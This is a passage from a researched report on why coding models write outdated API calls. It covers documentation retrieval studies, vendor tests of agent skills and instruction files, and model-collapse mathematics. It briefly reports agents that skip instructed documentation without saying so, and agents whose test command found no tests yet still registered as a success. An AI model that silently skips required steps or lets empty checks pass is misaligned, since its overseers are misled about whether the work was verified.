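In 2024, an Amazon team had already tied this pattern to how often a function appears in public code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues introduced CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 tasks that each require one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. GPT-4o wrote a valid call 93.66% of the time for functions that appeared more than 100 times, but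 only 38.58% of the time for functions that appeared ten times or fewer. A call counted as valid if the function would accept its arguments, even if it didn't do what the developer wanted.

### Which part of the page helps

Some parts of a documentation page are much more useful to a model than others. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Coder 7B different parts of the documentation. Its main test has 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions that 20 Python libraries added or changed after December 2023. The researchers kept a task only if Qwen failed it three times without help and a stronger model solved it with full information, so scores without documentation are close to zero by design.

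| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Description of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

An example shows a function's name, the order of its arguments and a plausible value for each, in a form the model can adapt, but it doesn't necessarily show what has changed. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions with a modified signature, but made almost no difference for new functions. This fits the idea that outdated memory causes the most errors when a function has changed. If an example doesn't use the new parameter, the model may fill in the rest from the old signature.

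Chen and colleagues also found that examples were the most valuable part of the documentation. Removing them cut Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's scores on the less common libraries from 66–82% to 22–39%, whereas removing the descriptions had little effect. Much of that drop came from search failures, because the keyword search relied on the examples to find the right page. When the team made sure the model got the right page, removing the examples cut scores from 79–90% to 56–84%.

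The result partly reversed when the example on the page solved a different problem from the model's task. Deleting the example then raised the scores of four of the five models, with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rising from 69% to 80%. The models had been copying the example's usage even though the task differed. Liu and colleagues tested for a related problem by substituting new examples that had not been used to build their tasks. Scores fell, but examples remained the most useful single component.

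For cloud functions, a list of required and optional arguments helped nearly as much as the full documentation page. With the right page guaranteed, the list raised the small model StarCoder2-3B from 41.8% to 86.8% in the Amazon test, and the full page, thirteen times as long, raised it to 88.8%. However, the test checks only whether the function accepts the arguments, and the list contains exactly the information needed for that.

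### When extra text makes the answer worse

All of these gains shrink when the model has to work from search results. In *NovelAPIBench*, the score fell from 71.4% with complete information to 51.0% when the information came from a search over many functions. The search sometimes missed the right function, but that explains only part of the drop. On the 960 tasks where every version of the search found the right function, the model still scored 6.4 points lower than when it received that function's information alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the search returned only part of what the model needed, or that the other results distracted it.

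Pages about the right function can mislead as well. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, asked models to write requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification of its endpoints, the addresses and request types it accepts. The right endpoint was among the five search results for 95% of tasks. When the open models had to write the whole request, the specification raised their average score from 13% to 22%. When the prompt already gave the endpoint, the gain disappeared, because models began adding unrequested parameters. For example, many models added an optional parameter that Asana's specification lists for every endpoint and that makes replies easier for people to read. On a second set of tasks, taken from real GitHub projects, search results had little effect on correctness.

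The largest loss was on calls that a model could already write correctly. Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4o one page of documentation for every task, using a search set to find the right page only half the time. The share of rare calls that were valid rose from 38.58% to 47.94%, but the share for common calls fell from 93.66% to 54.63%, and the overall average dropped by about 15 points. GPT-4o often followed an irrelevant page when it would otherwise have written the call correctly.

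Much of this loss came from the deliberately poor search. In tests with StarCoder2-3B, documentation stopped hurting performance on common calls once the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. Retrieving several pages instead of one also recovered some of the loss. Chen and colleagues saw little harm, but they used a much better search and less familiar libraries. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lost about 4% of tasks that it had solved from memory and gained 45% that it hadn't.

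Misra and colleagues tested live web search using agents built on models from 2024. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the GitChameleon problems in a single pass, but only 23.9% as an agent with the DuckDuckGo search engine. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score barely changed, from 45.1% to 46.0%. The agent setup differs from a single pass in other ways besides search, so search may not have caused GPT-4o's drop. When the agents could also run code, GPT-4o with DuckDuckGo rose to 33.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41.7% to 55.3%.

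### When to look something up

Jain and colleagues drew the obvious lesson, which is to search only when the model is likely to need it. Their method has the model write a draft call from memory first. Let $a$ be the function name in the draft, made up of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and let $I$ be the list of functions that exist. The system looks up documentation if

$$a \notin I \quad\text{or}\quad \min_i \, p(t_i) < 0.8$$

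The method searches if the model has invented a function or gave any part of the name a probability below 80%. The second test works because these probabilities track accuracy well, at least for cloud functions. With this rule, GPT-4o searched for 3.41% of common calls and 50.56% of rare ones, and 94.15% of common calls and 55.43% of rare ones were valid. The rule beat both never searching and always searching, even with the same poor search engine.

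The rule is good at spotting functions the model hardly knows, but it would miss many that have changed. In the Next.js logging example, a model with old training data would draft middleware.ts with high confidence, and the name would still be on the list, so the system would not search. A name the library has removed, like scipy.histogram, would fail the first test as long as the list is current. A function whose parameters have changed would pass both tests, because the rule checks only its name.

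A rule for software that changes would therefore need a different trigger, and the simplest is probably a comparison of dates. The assistant should open the documentation if the installed version came out after the model's knowledge cutoff or shortly before it, however confident the model's answer seems.

Searching too often does less harm if the search is accurate and the model can tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Training can improve the model's ability to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on tasks about some functions and tested it on others. With full information about the unfamiliar functions, it solved up to 85.3% of tasks, compared with 71.3% before the training. Without that information, it still solved almost none. The training taught the model to use documentation better but did not remove its need for documentation.

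### Checking the code as well as supplying the page

Error messages from running the code often helped models more than documentation did. When a model failed a GitChameleon problem, Misra and colleagues showed it the error message from a visible test and let it try again. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 65.9% on the hidden tests, compared with 56.1% with documentation. GPT-4.1 reached 63.4% with error messages and 58.5% with documentation. The comparison somewhat favours error messages, because the visible test also reveals part of what the hidden tests check. A developer without a test benefits less from this method.

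Another option is to prevent the model from writing an invalid call. Maninger and colleagues turned each service's specification into rules that block any token leading to an endpoint or parameter that doesn't exist. Invented endpoints and parameters fell to zero, and on the synthetic tasks every model wrote more correct requests. The rules guarantee only that a request is valid, so a model can still choose the wrong endpoint. The search results helped with this. With both the rules and the search results, DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 67% of the tasks that required a whole request, compared with 58% for GPT-4o with neither.

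*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) describes a single system that works out which libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and writes the program. It then checks the program against the documentation and tries to compile it, correcting it if necessary. The 300 test tasks use LangChain and four other fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications. Because LangChain has moved many of its components between packages, GPT-5.2 made errors in the paper's opening example. Asked for a program that answers questions about a PDF, it wrote three import lines that the current version rejects.

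The system improved all five models. GPT-5 went from 81% of programs correct to 85%, and Llama 3 from 61% to 77%. These percentages overstate every model's accuracy because the formula counts programs that compile, and Python will compile a program that imports a nonexistent module. The number of library errors, a more informative measure, fell from 168 to 104 for GPT-5 and from 196 to 114 for DeepSeek-V3. When the team switched off the documentation search and kept the other steps, DeepSeek-V3 made 177 errors, so most of the improvement depended on the documentation.

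GPT-5, the newest model in the studies that supply full documentation, still made familiar kinds of errors with the documentation, but fewer of them. Invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, unused imports (which rarely break anything) from 27 to 9, and uses of deprecated libraries from 49 to 31. Imports from the wrong location, the error closest to writing middleware.ts instead of proxy.ts, fell only from 35 to 31.

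## Software makers' tests of coding agents with documentation access

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the documentation and put it in the model's input, but a coding agent in a real project usually has to fetch it. Vercel and Google measured how well this works with their own products. Both have a commercial interest in good results, since Vercel sells hosting for sites built with Next.js and Google sells access to its Gemini models through the library it tested. Each company also wrote the tasks, the documentation and the criteria for passing.

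### Vercel's index

In January 2026 Vercel's engineers gave a coding agent tasks that need features new in Next.js 16, including proxy.ts. They compared four setups:

- No documentation.
- A skill, which is a package of instructions and documentation that the agent can open when it needs them. Until then the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description.
- The same skill, plus a sentence telling the agent to explore the project and then open the skill. The sentence went into AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent software loads in every session.
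- No skill, but an 8 KB index inside AGENTS.md that lists where to find each documentation file.

The code had to build, satisfy a linter (a program that checks for likely mistakes) and pass tests of its behaviour.

| Setup | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Optional skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to open it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
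| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel did not name the model or give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table is consistent with 19 tasks. If there were 19, the agent solved 10 without documentation and all 19 with the index. The drop from 63% to 58% on the tests would then be a difference of one task, which is too small to support Vercel's suggestion that an unopened skill distracts the agent.

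The agent never opened the optional skill in 56% of cases. That can't fully explain the flat score, because the agent opened it in the other 44% and still passed no more tasks overall. Perhaps it opened the skill mostly for tasks it could already do. With the explicit instruction, it opened the skill more than 95% of the time, but 21% of tasks still failed.

The wording of that instruction also mattered. When Vercel's engineers told the agent it must open the skill, it followed the documentation closely and paid too little attention to the project. In a caching task, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the configuration file. When they told it to explore the project first, it got both right.

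Vercel's working theory is that the index performed better because the agent never has to decide whether to look something up, has the index in its input on every turn, and doesn't have to choose whether to read or explore first. The first reason is overstated, since the index contains file locations rather than the documentation itself and the agent still has to open a file.

The logging request shows that agents can fail at this remaining step. Vercel's index included an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" to what the model learned in training. According to the engineers' note on the Next.js code change, agents given the same instruction scored 0% on "Log every request to the console" and kept creating middleware.ts. With a stronger version, saying the agent must read the documentation, they scored roughly 20–40%. Only "What you remember is WRONG" worked reliably, in six runs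 out of six.

The engineers think that this phrase makes the model less confident in its memory. But they changed several things at once. The new text also opened with "STOP" and told the agent to search the documentation before any task. Six runs is also very few, since an instruction that works only 61% of the time would succeed six times in a row about one time in twenty. By contrast, *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for 20,400 trials of when agents open skills, requires 60 successes out of 60 before accepting a task and its skill as a baseline.

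Telling a model that its memory is wrong is also accurate only while the model's training data predates the framework version. In March, the Next.js notice to agents still described their training data as outdated. The current notice says only that details "may" differ from that data.

### Google's 117 prompts

Google's test covered the library replacement McDonald described in his talk. For *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) wrote 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript programs that use Gemini. Their skill lists the current models and libraries, gives a short example for each library, and links to the live documentation. Models answered each prompt first unaided, then with the skill and a tool for downloading pages.

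Without Google's Gemini API Agent Skill, Gemini 3 Pro passed 6.8% of the 117 prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, or 113 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

A prompt counted as failed if the program used one of Google's old libraries. A program that imported the new library and then called a function that doesn't exist would pass. The score therefore measures how often the model picked the right library. Picking the wrong one is a real problem for Google's customers, but the score doesn't measure how often they got a working program. McDonald called the method "scrappy" in a talk transcribed by Conffab.

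Every model failed a prompt from a user who wanted Gemini 2.0 Flash to return its whole answer at once instead of in pieces. The mention of Gemini 2.0 Flash probably caused the failure. McDonald explained that training data ties such model names strongly to the old library, so including one in a request makes an outdated answer more likely.

The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less from the skill, which Schmid and McDonald attributed to weaker reasoning. Part of the shortfall came from an early version of the skill that pointed agents to the two long specifications mentioned earlier. When the team deleted those links, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 70%; it had scored zero without the skill. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May, scored more than 70% without the skill, helped by newer training data and direct training on the library, but it needed the skill to reach 90%.

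Google later added a documentation server, which agents can query for pages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In *Optimize skills for MCP + Skill combo (96.3% eval pass rate)*, posted on Google's public code repository, treyn-create (2026) reported pass rates of 7.7% for the unaided model, 72.6% with the server, 82.9% with the skill and 96.3% with both. The post names the model as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one place and Gemini 3 Flash in another. Both are smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the similarity between this 96.3% and the earlier 96.6% does not show that the server adds nothing.

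Google's *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* also claims 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than with no help. The comparison favors the tools because the unaided model is almost always wrong. If the figure is total tokens divided by correct answers, and comes from the same runs as the pass rates, a pass rate 12.5 times as high implies about 4.6 times as many tokens per prompt.

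### Why the academic scores are lower

For Google, much of the difference comes from how it defines a pass. Its criterion resembles Ashik and colleagues' adoption rate, which was much higher than the share of adopting programs that ran. Google didn't publish how many programs ran. Vercel's criterion is stricter because its tests check what the code does, so a lenient definition can't explain its 100% pass rate.

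The choice of documentation probably matters more for Vercel. The search in GitChameleon often missed the documents a problem needed, whereas Vercel's index covers exactly the installed version of one framework. Google's skill makes the search even easier because it names the current library, so opening the skill gives the agent what it needs to pass.

Stronger models also explain part of the gap. Next.js publishes an updated version of Vercel's test, and by early November 2026 five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, had passed every task without documentation. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 82% without it and 100% with it. These scores are generous because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass a task 94% of the time.

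For the strongest agents, the advantage Vercel measured in January has disappeared on these tasks. They may now remember Next.js 16, or they may work out the answer by running the project, and the score does not show which. The next time a file is renamed, they will be in the same position as the January agent until they are trained on newer data.

Finally, the companies picked tasks on which documentation was likely to help. Vercel deliberately added tests for features missing from the models' training data. Gains vary widely in other tests. NVIDIA tested more than 300 skills for its own products, and average correctness rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. But the overall gain ranged from about 2 points for one product to 46 for another, and NVIDIA ran most skills only once per task. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark from outside these companies that covers many fields, reports an average gain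 of 16.2 points from curated skills, but only 4.5 in software engineering.

Always-loaded instructions help little when the agent already has the facts it needs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without project instructions and 55.6% with them, whether they were always loaded or available on demand. Codex passed 58.8% without instructions, 56.9% when they were always loaded and 52.9% when they were available on demand. The near misses mostly came from poor execution, such as a complete optimisation with a bug in it. The study is too small to detect modest effects, but *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also found no significant improvement in task success. These project files typically describe conventions and test commands, not a renamed feature, so the results don't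 contradict Vercel's.

### An outside replication

*Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong*, by a developer at the software company Codeminer42, comes closest to independently replicating Vercel's test. On 31 React and Next.js tasks, the agent never opened a skill without prompting, while instructions in AGENTS.md led to pass rates of 76–90%. The results support Vercel's ranking but not its perfect score.

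The developer suspected that testing with a single prompt puts skills at a disadvantage, because an agent has more context later in a conversation. So the next test used five conversations of three or four turns with Claude Opus 4.6, about ordinary programming habits such as writing tests first. The agent opened a skill in 1 of 17 turns by default, in 5 when an always-loaded file told it to, and in 10 when a plugin inserted a very forceful instruction at the start of the session. The post reports these as 6%, 33% and 66%, which assumes 15 turns, but its tables list 17. When the agent received the guidelines, it followed them about equally well whichever way they were delivered.

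### Agents that don't look

Other software makers also found that agents sometimes fail to open the documentation they need. In *Evaluating Skills*, Robert Xu of LangChain (2026) found that Claude Code completed 82% of tasks with the company's skills and 9% without them. On one task it never opened the relevant skill, and adding a prompt to use skills raised the rate only to 70%. With about 20 similar skills installed, the agent sometimes opened the wrong one. Engineers at PagerDuty split their coding standards into several skills and found that in a few trials the agent opened none of them and worked without any standards. An agent's reply may not show that it skipped a skill.

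How often agents open skills seems to depend mainly on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), some combinations of model and agent software opened no skills, while one opened them in all 40 audits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never opened them, whichever agent software it ran in. This gives some reason to expect agents to open skills more often as models improve.

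Records of real work suggest that agents seldom use reference documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 coding sessions. Agents interacted with documentation in 56.7% of them, but mostly with instruction files and their own notes. Reference pages for software interfaces made up 1.3% of these interactions, and only 7.5% of interactions followed a failure. Gao and Chen found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against documentation. Their records exclude pages that agents read on the web, so the real share of reference reading is probably higher.

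Agents can stop following an instruction during a session even when it remains in their input. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that completed a task with an online service and then received a related task after the service had changed. With complete documentation available, they succeeded 46% of the time. A notice that the service had changed raised this only to 50%. When the system prompt told agents to check the documentation before writing, 98% did so in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one, and success fell to 29%. When the instruction was next to the request, every agent searched the documentation.

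Searching did not help when the documentation lacked the answer. Instructing agents to read back what the service had actually stored and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This external check does not rely on the agent suspecting that its knowledge is out of date.

A maker could remove the decision by loading the documentation into every request, but this uses many tokens. Google's first instruction file took almost 6,000 tokens, which the agent had to process even when a developer was only changing the colours of a page. The skill takes about 100 tokens until the agent opens it, and then about 1,500 more. An index like Vercel's is a compromise that works for one framework, but 20 libraries with 8 KB indexes would add 160 KB to every request.

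### Saved instructions go stale too

A skill or an AGENTS.md file also contains knowledge from a certain date. McDonald warned that developers get no notice when their copy of Google's skill is a year old and have to run the update themselves. An outdated skill could lead an up-to-date model to use the wrong library.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated lines in instruction files affect agents. One such line, in the AGENTS.md of the code-analysis tool pyflow, gave a command for testing a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the call still counted as a success because the agents had passed its output through another program. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing.

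The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, though Sonnet 5.5 made about two extra tool calls per run. The other two outdated lines in the study did no detectable harm, and agents never followed one of the two because their tasks did not require it. But in 732 runs no agent corrected an instruction file, so the same error would remain for the next session. Outdated instructions may be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 code repositories.

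An old instruction that still works, such as one to put request logging in middleware.ts, would not even cause a detour. Agent software also gives such instructions a lot of weight. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code introduces the instruction file as overriding default behaviour, while the project's code reaches the model only as tool output. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed instructions that conflicted with the existing code in 90.1% of the choices scored. Adding one sentence that told them to prioritise the code reversed the tendency.

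Vercel now avoids most of this by replacing the documentation stored in a project whenever Next.js is upgraded. Since version 16.3, the development server has also updated the notice in AGENTS.md that points to the documentation. In the same release, Next.js retired its skills that taught framework knowledge and kept only those for procedures with many steps, such as moving a whole site to a new caching system.

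Google currently recommends using a skill, the documentation server and always-loaded rules together. The suggested rules tell agents to consult the live documentation first, which should stay good advice. They also specify which library to use and which ones never to use, and those instructions will be wrong if Google replaces its library again.

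## The mathematics of training on model output

Documentation, skills and instruction files don't change a model's weights, but training on model output does. Researchers call model-written text synthetic data when a lab trains on it. Nobody can know in advance how repeated training on model-written text from the web will affect future models, but arithmetic is enough to work out what happens in a simplified version of the process.

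### One hundred answers at a time

Suppose that 100 pages answer one question, and a single page gives a solution that the others don't mention. A model learns the shares of the different answers perfectly and writes 100 new ones, picking each at random according to those shares. The next model trains only on the new 100. The chance that the rare solution is missing from them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

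If that happens, the solution never returns, because later models can only repeat answers that are in their training data.

Nothing in this process favours common answers. The rare solution often drops to zero but sometimes doubles or triples, so its expected share is still 1% after every round. Luck alone eventually removes every answer but one, and each answer's chance of being the last equals its starting share. If 95 pages use middleware.ts and five use proxy.ts, the pool ends up entirely middleware.ts in 95% of cases, and settling on one answer takes about 40 rounds on average. This process is called sampling drift, and it also makes gene variants spread and die out in small populations.

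A convenient measure of variety is the chance that two randomly picked answers differ. If answer $i$ has share $p_i$, this is $V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Two random picks from a batch of 100 land on the same page one time in 100, and otherwise they are independent draws from the previous round's shares. The expected variety therefore falls by 1% per round:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) V_t$$

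Half of it is gone after 69 rounds.

All this assumes the replace regime, in which each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. In the accumulate regime, each new batch joins all earlier data, including the original human pages. After round $k$ the pool holds $100k$ answers and only 100 of them are new, so luck moves the shares $1/k$ as far as it would under replacement. The loss of variety depends on the square of that movement, so round $k$ removes a fraction $1/(100k^2)$ of what is left. The human pages are round 1, so the total loss is at most

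$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{1}{100k^2} \approx 0.65\%$$

Endless rounds of accumulation reduce variety less than one round of replacement. The rare solution also can't vanish, because its original page stays in the pool. Its share still drifts by about 0.8 percentage points in a typical run, a large change for a share that started at 1%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation is much closer to reality than replacement. Existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They add that even under replacement, it would take very long for only one outcome to remain. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public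 text, labs could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

That calculation is reassuring about text as a whole, but less so about a narrow question, where the relevant number is how many pages discuss it. For a question about a file renamed last month, that could well be under 100. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

### Errors that all point the same way

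Resampling theory covers only random sampling error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), which analyses a similar process for language models, acknowledges this limit, since its framework assumes that every model is unbiased. Real models also make systematic errors, which push every generation in the same direction.

Temperature is an easy example to calculate. This setting sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it writes. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, include it in their equations. If the model has learned probability $\theta_i$ for answer $i$, then at temperature $T$ it writes that answer with probability

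$$\tau_i(\theta) = \frac{\theta_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ nothing changes. At $T=0.5$ the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A 5% share for proxy.ts becomes 0.28% after one round of replacement, and less than a thousandth of a percent after two. Writing more answers doesn't help, because the loss doesn't depend on sample size.

Accumulation only slows this down. If each round adds as many pages as there were originally, the share of proxy.ts is still about 0.5% after ten rounds. But hardly any new page contains the answer, so the share keeps shrinking towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, moving all answers, including the bad ones, towards equal shares. In earlier work that Marchi and colleagues build on, a model without fresh human data very probably ends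 up near one of these extremes.

Other systematic errors behave similarly. In diffusion image generators, a numerical approximation called truncation is enough on its own to make recursive training drift from the real data, according to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters, in which a biased estimate speeds up collapse and the dataset must grow faster to prevent it. A systematic bias can also be useful, as when a lab keeps only code that passes an external check and the drift favours working code.

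### Refitting a line to its own output

The best-known comparison of the two regimes uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from several inputs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, start with $T$ real examples (this $T$ has nothing to do with temperature). In each example the right answer is

$$y = x \cdot w^* + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ inputs, $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from these examples by least squares. It then labels the same $T$ sets of inputs itself, with fresh noise of the same size added, and the second model learns from those labels. This continues for $n$ generations.

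The test error $E$ is the expected squared gap between the last model's predictions and the true values $x \cdot w^*$ on new real inputs. If the inputs are independent with unit variance and $T \ge d+2$, the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

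Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved the replace formula, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the error never exceeds $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots = \pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times the first model's error, no matter how many generations follow. The 0.65% in the resampling example comes from the same sum without its first term.

The difference comes from how heavily each method weights new noise. Under replacement, generation $n$ keeps the previous model's error and adds its own noise at full strength. Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only $1/n$ of the pool, so its noise enters at $1/n$ strength and adds $1/n^2$ to the squared error. The old noise is not diluted, because each new batch comes from the current model and reproduces its errors.

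With 32 inputs, 100 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.48. After ten generations the error is 4.8 under replacement and 0.74 under accumulation, and under accumulation it never exceeds 0.79. The tenth model under accumulation is trained on 100 real and 900 synthetic examples, and it is still worse than the first model, which had only the 100 real ones. A model trained on 1,000 real examples would have an error of 0.033.

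Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows at the same pace but contains only the latest model's output. The error of models trained this way grows like the logarithm of the number of generations, which is slow but has no limit. So keeping the old data limits the error in a way that a bigger dataset alone does not.

The proof assumes that the models are unbiased and that the fitted model has the right form. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir to caution that accumulation avoids collapse only under regularity conditions. Temperature is a simple case in which the guarantee fails.

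### When more data stops helping

A few months after the accumulation result, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even 1% synthetic data can stop a growing training set from improving a model, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

They also use linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. Real examples follow the true weights, and synthetic examples follow different ones. Let $N$ be the total number of examples, $p$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the answers that the two sets of weights give. When there are many more examples than inputs, the test error is approximately

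$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which sets a floor on the error. This floor is called strong model collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues also tried giving synthetic examples a different weight from real ones, which assumes that the lab can tell them apart. Any fixed weight above zero still leaves a floor, and with enough data the best choice is to ignore the synthetic examples.

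Suppose $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, so that the synthetic answers are off by as much as the noise. At a 10% synthetic share, the floor is 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 100 examples per input. At a 1% share, the floor is 0.0001, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples per input. The 1% result is correct, but at that share the floor matters only when a model's ordinary error is already very small.

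The error floor depends more on the theorem's assumptions than on whether a model wrote the data. Dohmatob and colleagues call data synthetic if its distribution differs from the one they test the model on. Outdated pages by human programmers would qualify, and 950 correct but old tutorials for middleware.ts could impose the same kind of floor on answers about Next.js 16. The theorem also holds the synthetic share and the mismatch $c^2$ fixed while the dataset grows without limit. If the model that writes the synthetic data improves, $c^2$ shrinks and the floor falls. In the accumulation example, the initial mismatch is the first model's error, which drops from 0.48 to 0.033 if the lab begins with 1,000 real examples instead of 100.

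The same paper's tests on neural networks support part of this. On images of handwritten digits, with noise added to the synthetic labels, error levelled off as the theory predicts. On children's stories, small GPT-2 language models improved more slowly with more synthetic text, but the researchers did not see error level off, though they expected it to at larger scales. A later study of large-scale pre-training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), found that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily hurt performance. Most of the benefits came from human text that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text written by a model often hurt performance, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

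### How much fresh human data is enough

A lab that trains a new model on newer web pages gets some recent human writing along with the machine text. Several papers from 2026 examine how much of that human writing is needed when models are repeatedly trained on this mix and nobody can tell the two apart.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work with almost exactly the resampling example, in which a model learns the shares of different answers. The 100 original pages are only a sample of what programmers in general would answer, so the first model already has an error, $R_0$ (the expected squared distance between its shares and the true ones). In the replace regime, suppose that a fraction $f$ of each new batch of $n$ answers comes from people. The error then settles at

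$$R_\infty = \frac{R_0}{1 - \frac{n-1}{n}(1-f)^2}$$

For batches of 100 this gives:

| Fresh human share of each batch | Final error, as a multiple of the first model's |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 5% | 9.4 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 |

A small share of human data helps a great deal, but if the batches stay the same size, no later model beats the first one. If the batches keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error goes to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that without fresh human data, a lab can learn nothing from the later batches that it couldn't have learned at least as well from the original pages, even if the data accumulates.

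Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for the accumulate regime, in a model that estimates the average and spread of bell-curve data. In round $t$, let $b_t$ be the number of new examples, $f_t$ the fraction of them that are human, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding them. The model converges to the truth if and only if

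$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} f_t \, \frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the pool made up of new human data from that round, and the sum of these shares must grow without limit. Any fixed human fraction of each batch meets this condition, even 1%. With equal batches, a fraction that falls like $1/\log t$ also meets it, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.

Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analysed a similar model at Google Research and found that the squared error after $t$ rounds behaves like

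$$\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t^{2f}}$$

up to constant factors. As long as at least half of each batch is human, the first term dominates, and the model improves at the same rate as with purely human data. Below half, the second term takes over. Each round corrects only a fraction $f/t$ of the old error, so early mistakes fade slowly. With 10% human data, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, where purely human data would need twice as many. Labs have released only a handful of model generations, so the guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use to them at that share.

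A lab could try to raise the human share by filtering out machine text. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, a detector that discards 10% of human answers and keeps half of the synthetic ones raises a 10% human share to about 17%. Papernot expected detection to get harder as models improve, and this holds even for an ideal detector, but text that closely matches human writing also does less damage.

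All of these guarantees assume that the models have no lasting systematic error. In Marchi and colleagues' equation, a temperature of 0.5 introduces such an error. If every round uses equal amounts of synthetic and fresh human data, the human data stops the share of proxy.ts from falling below about 2.5% but doesn't restore it to the original 5%.

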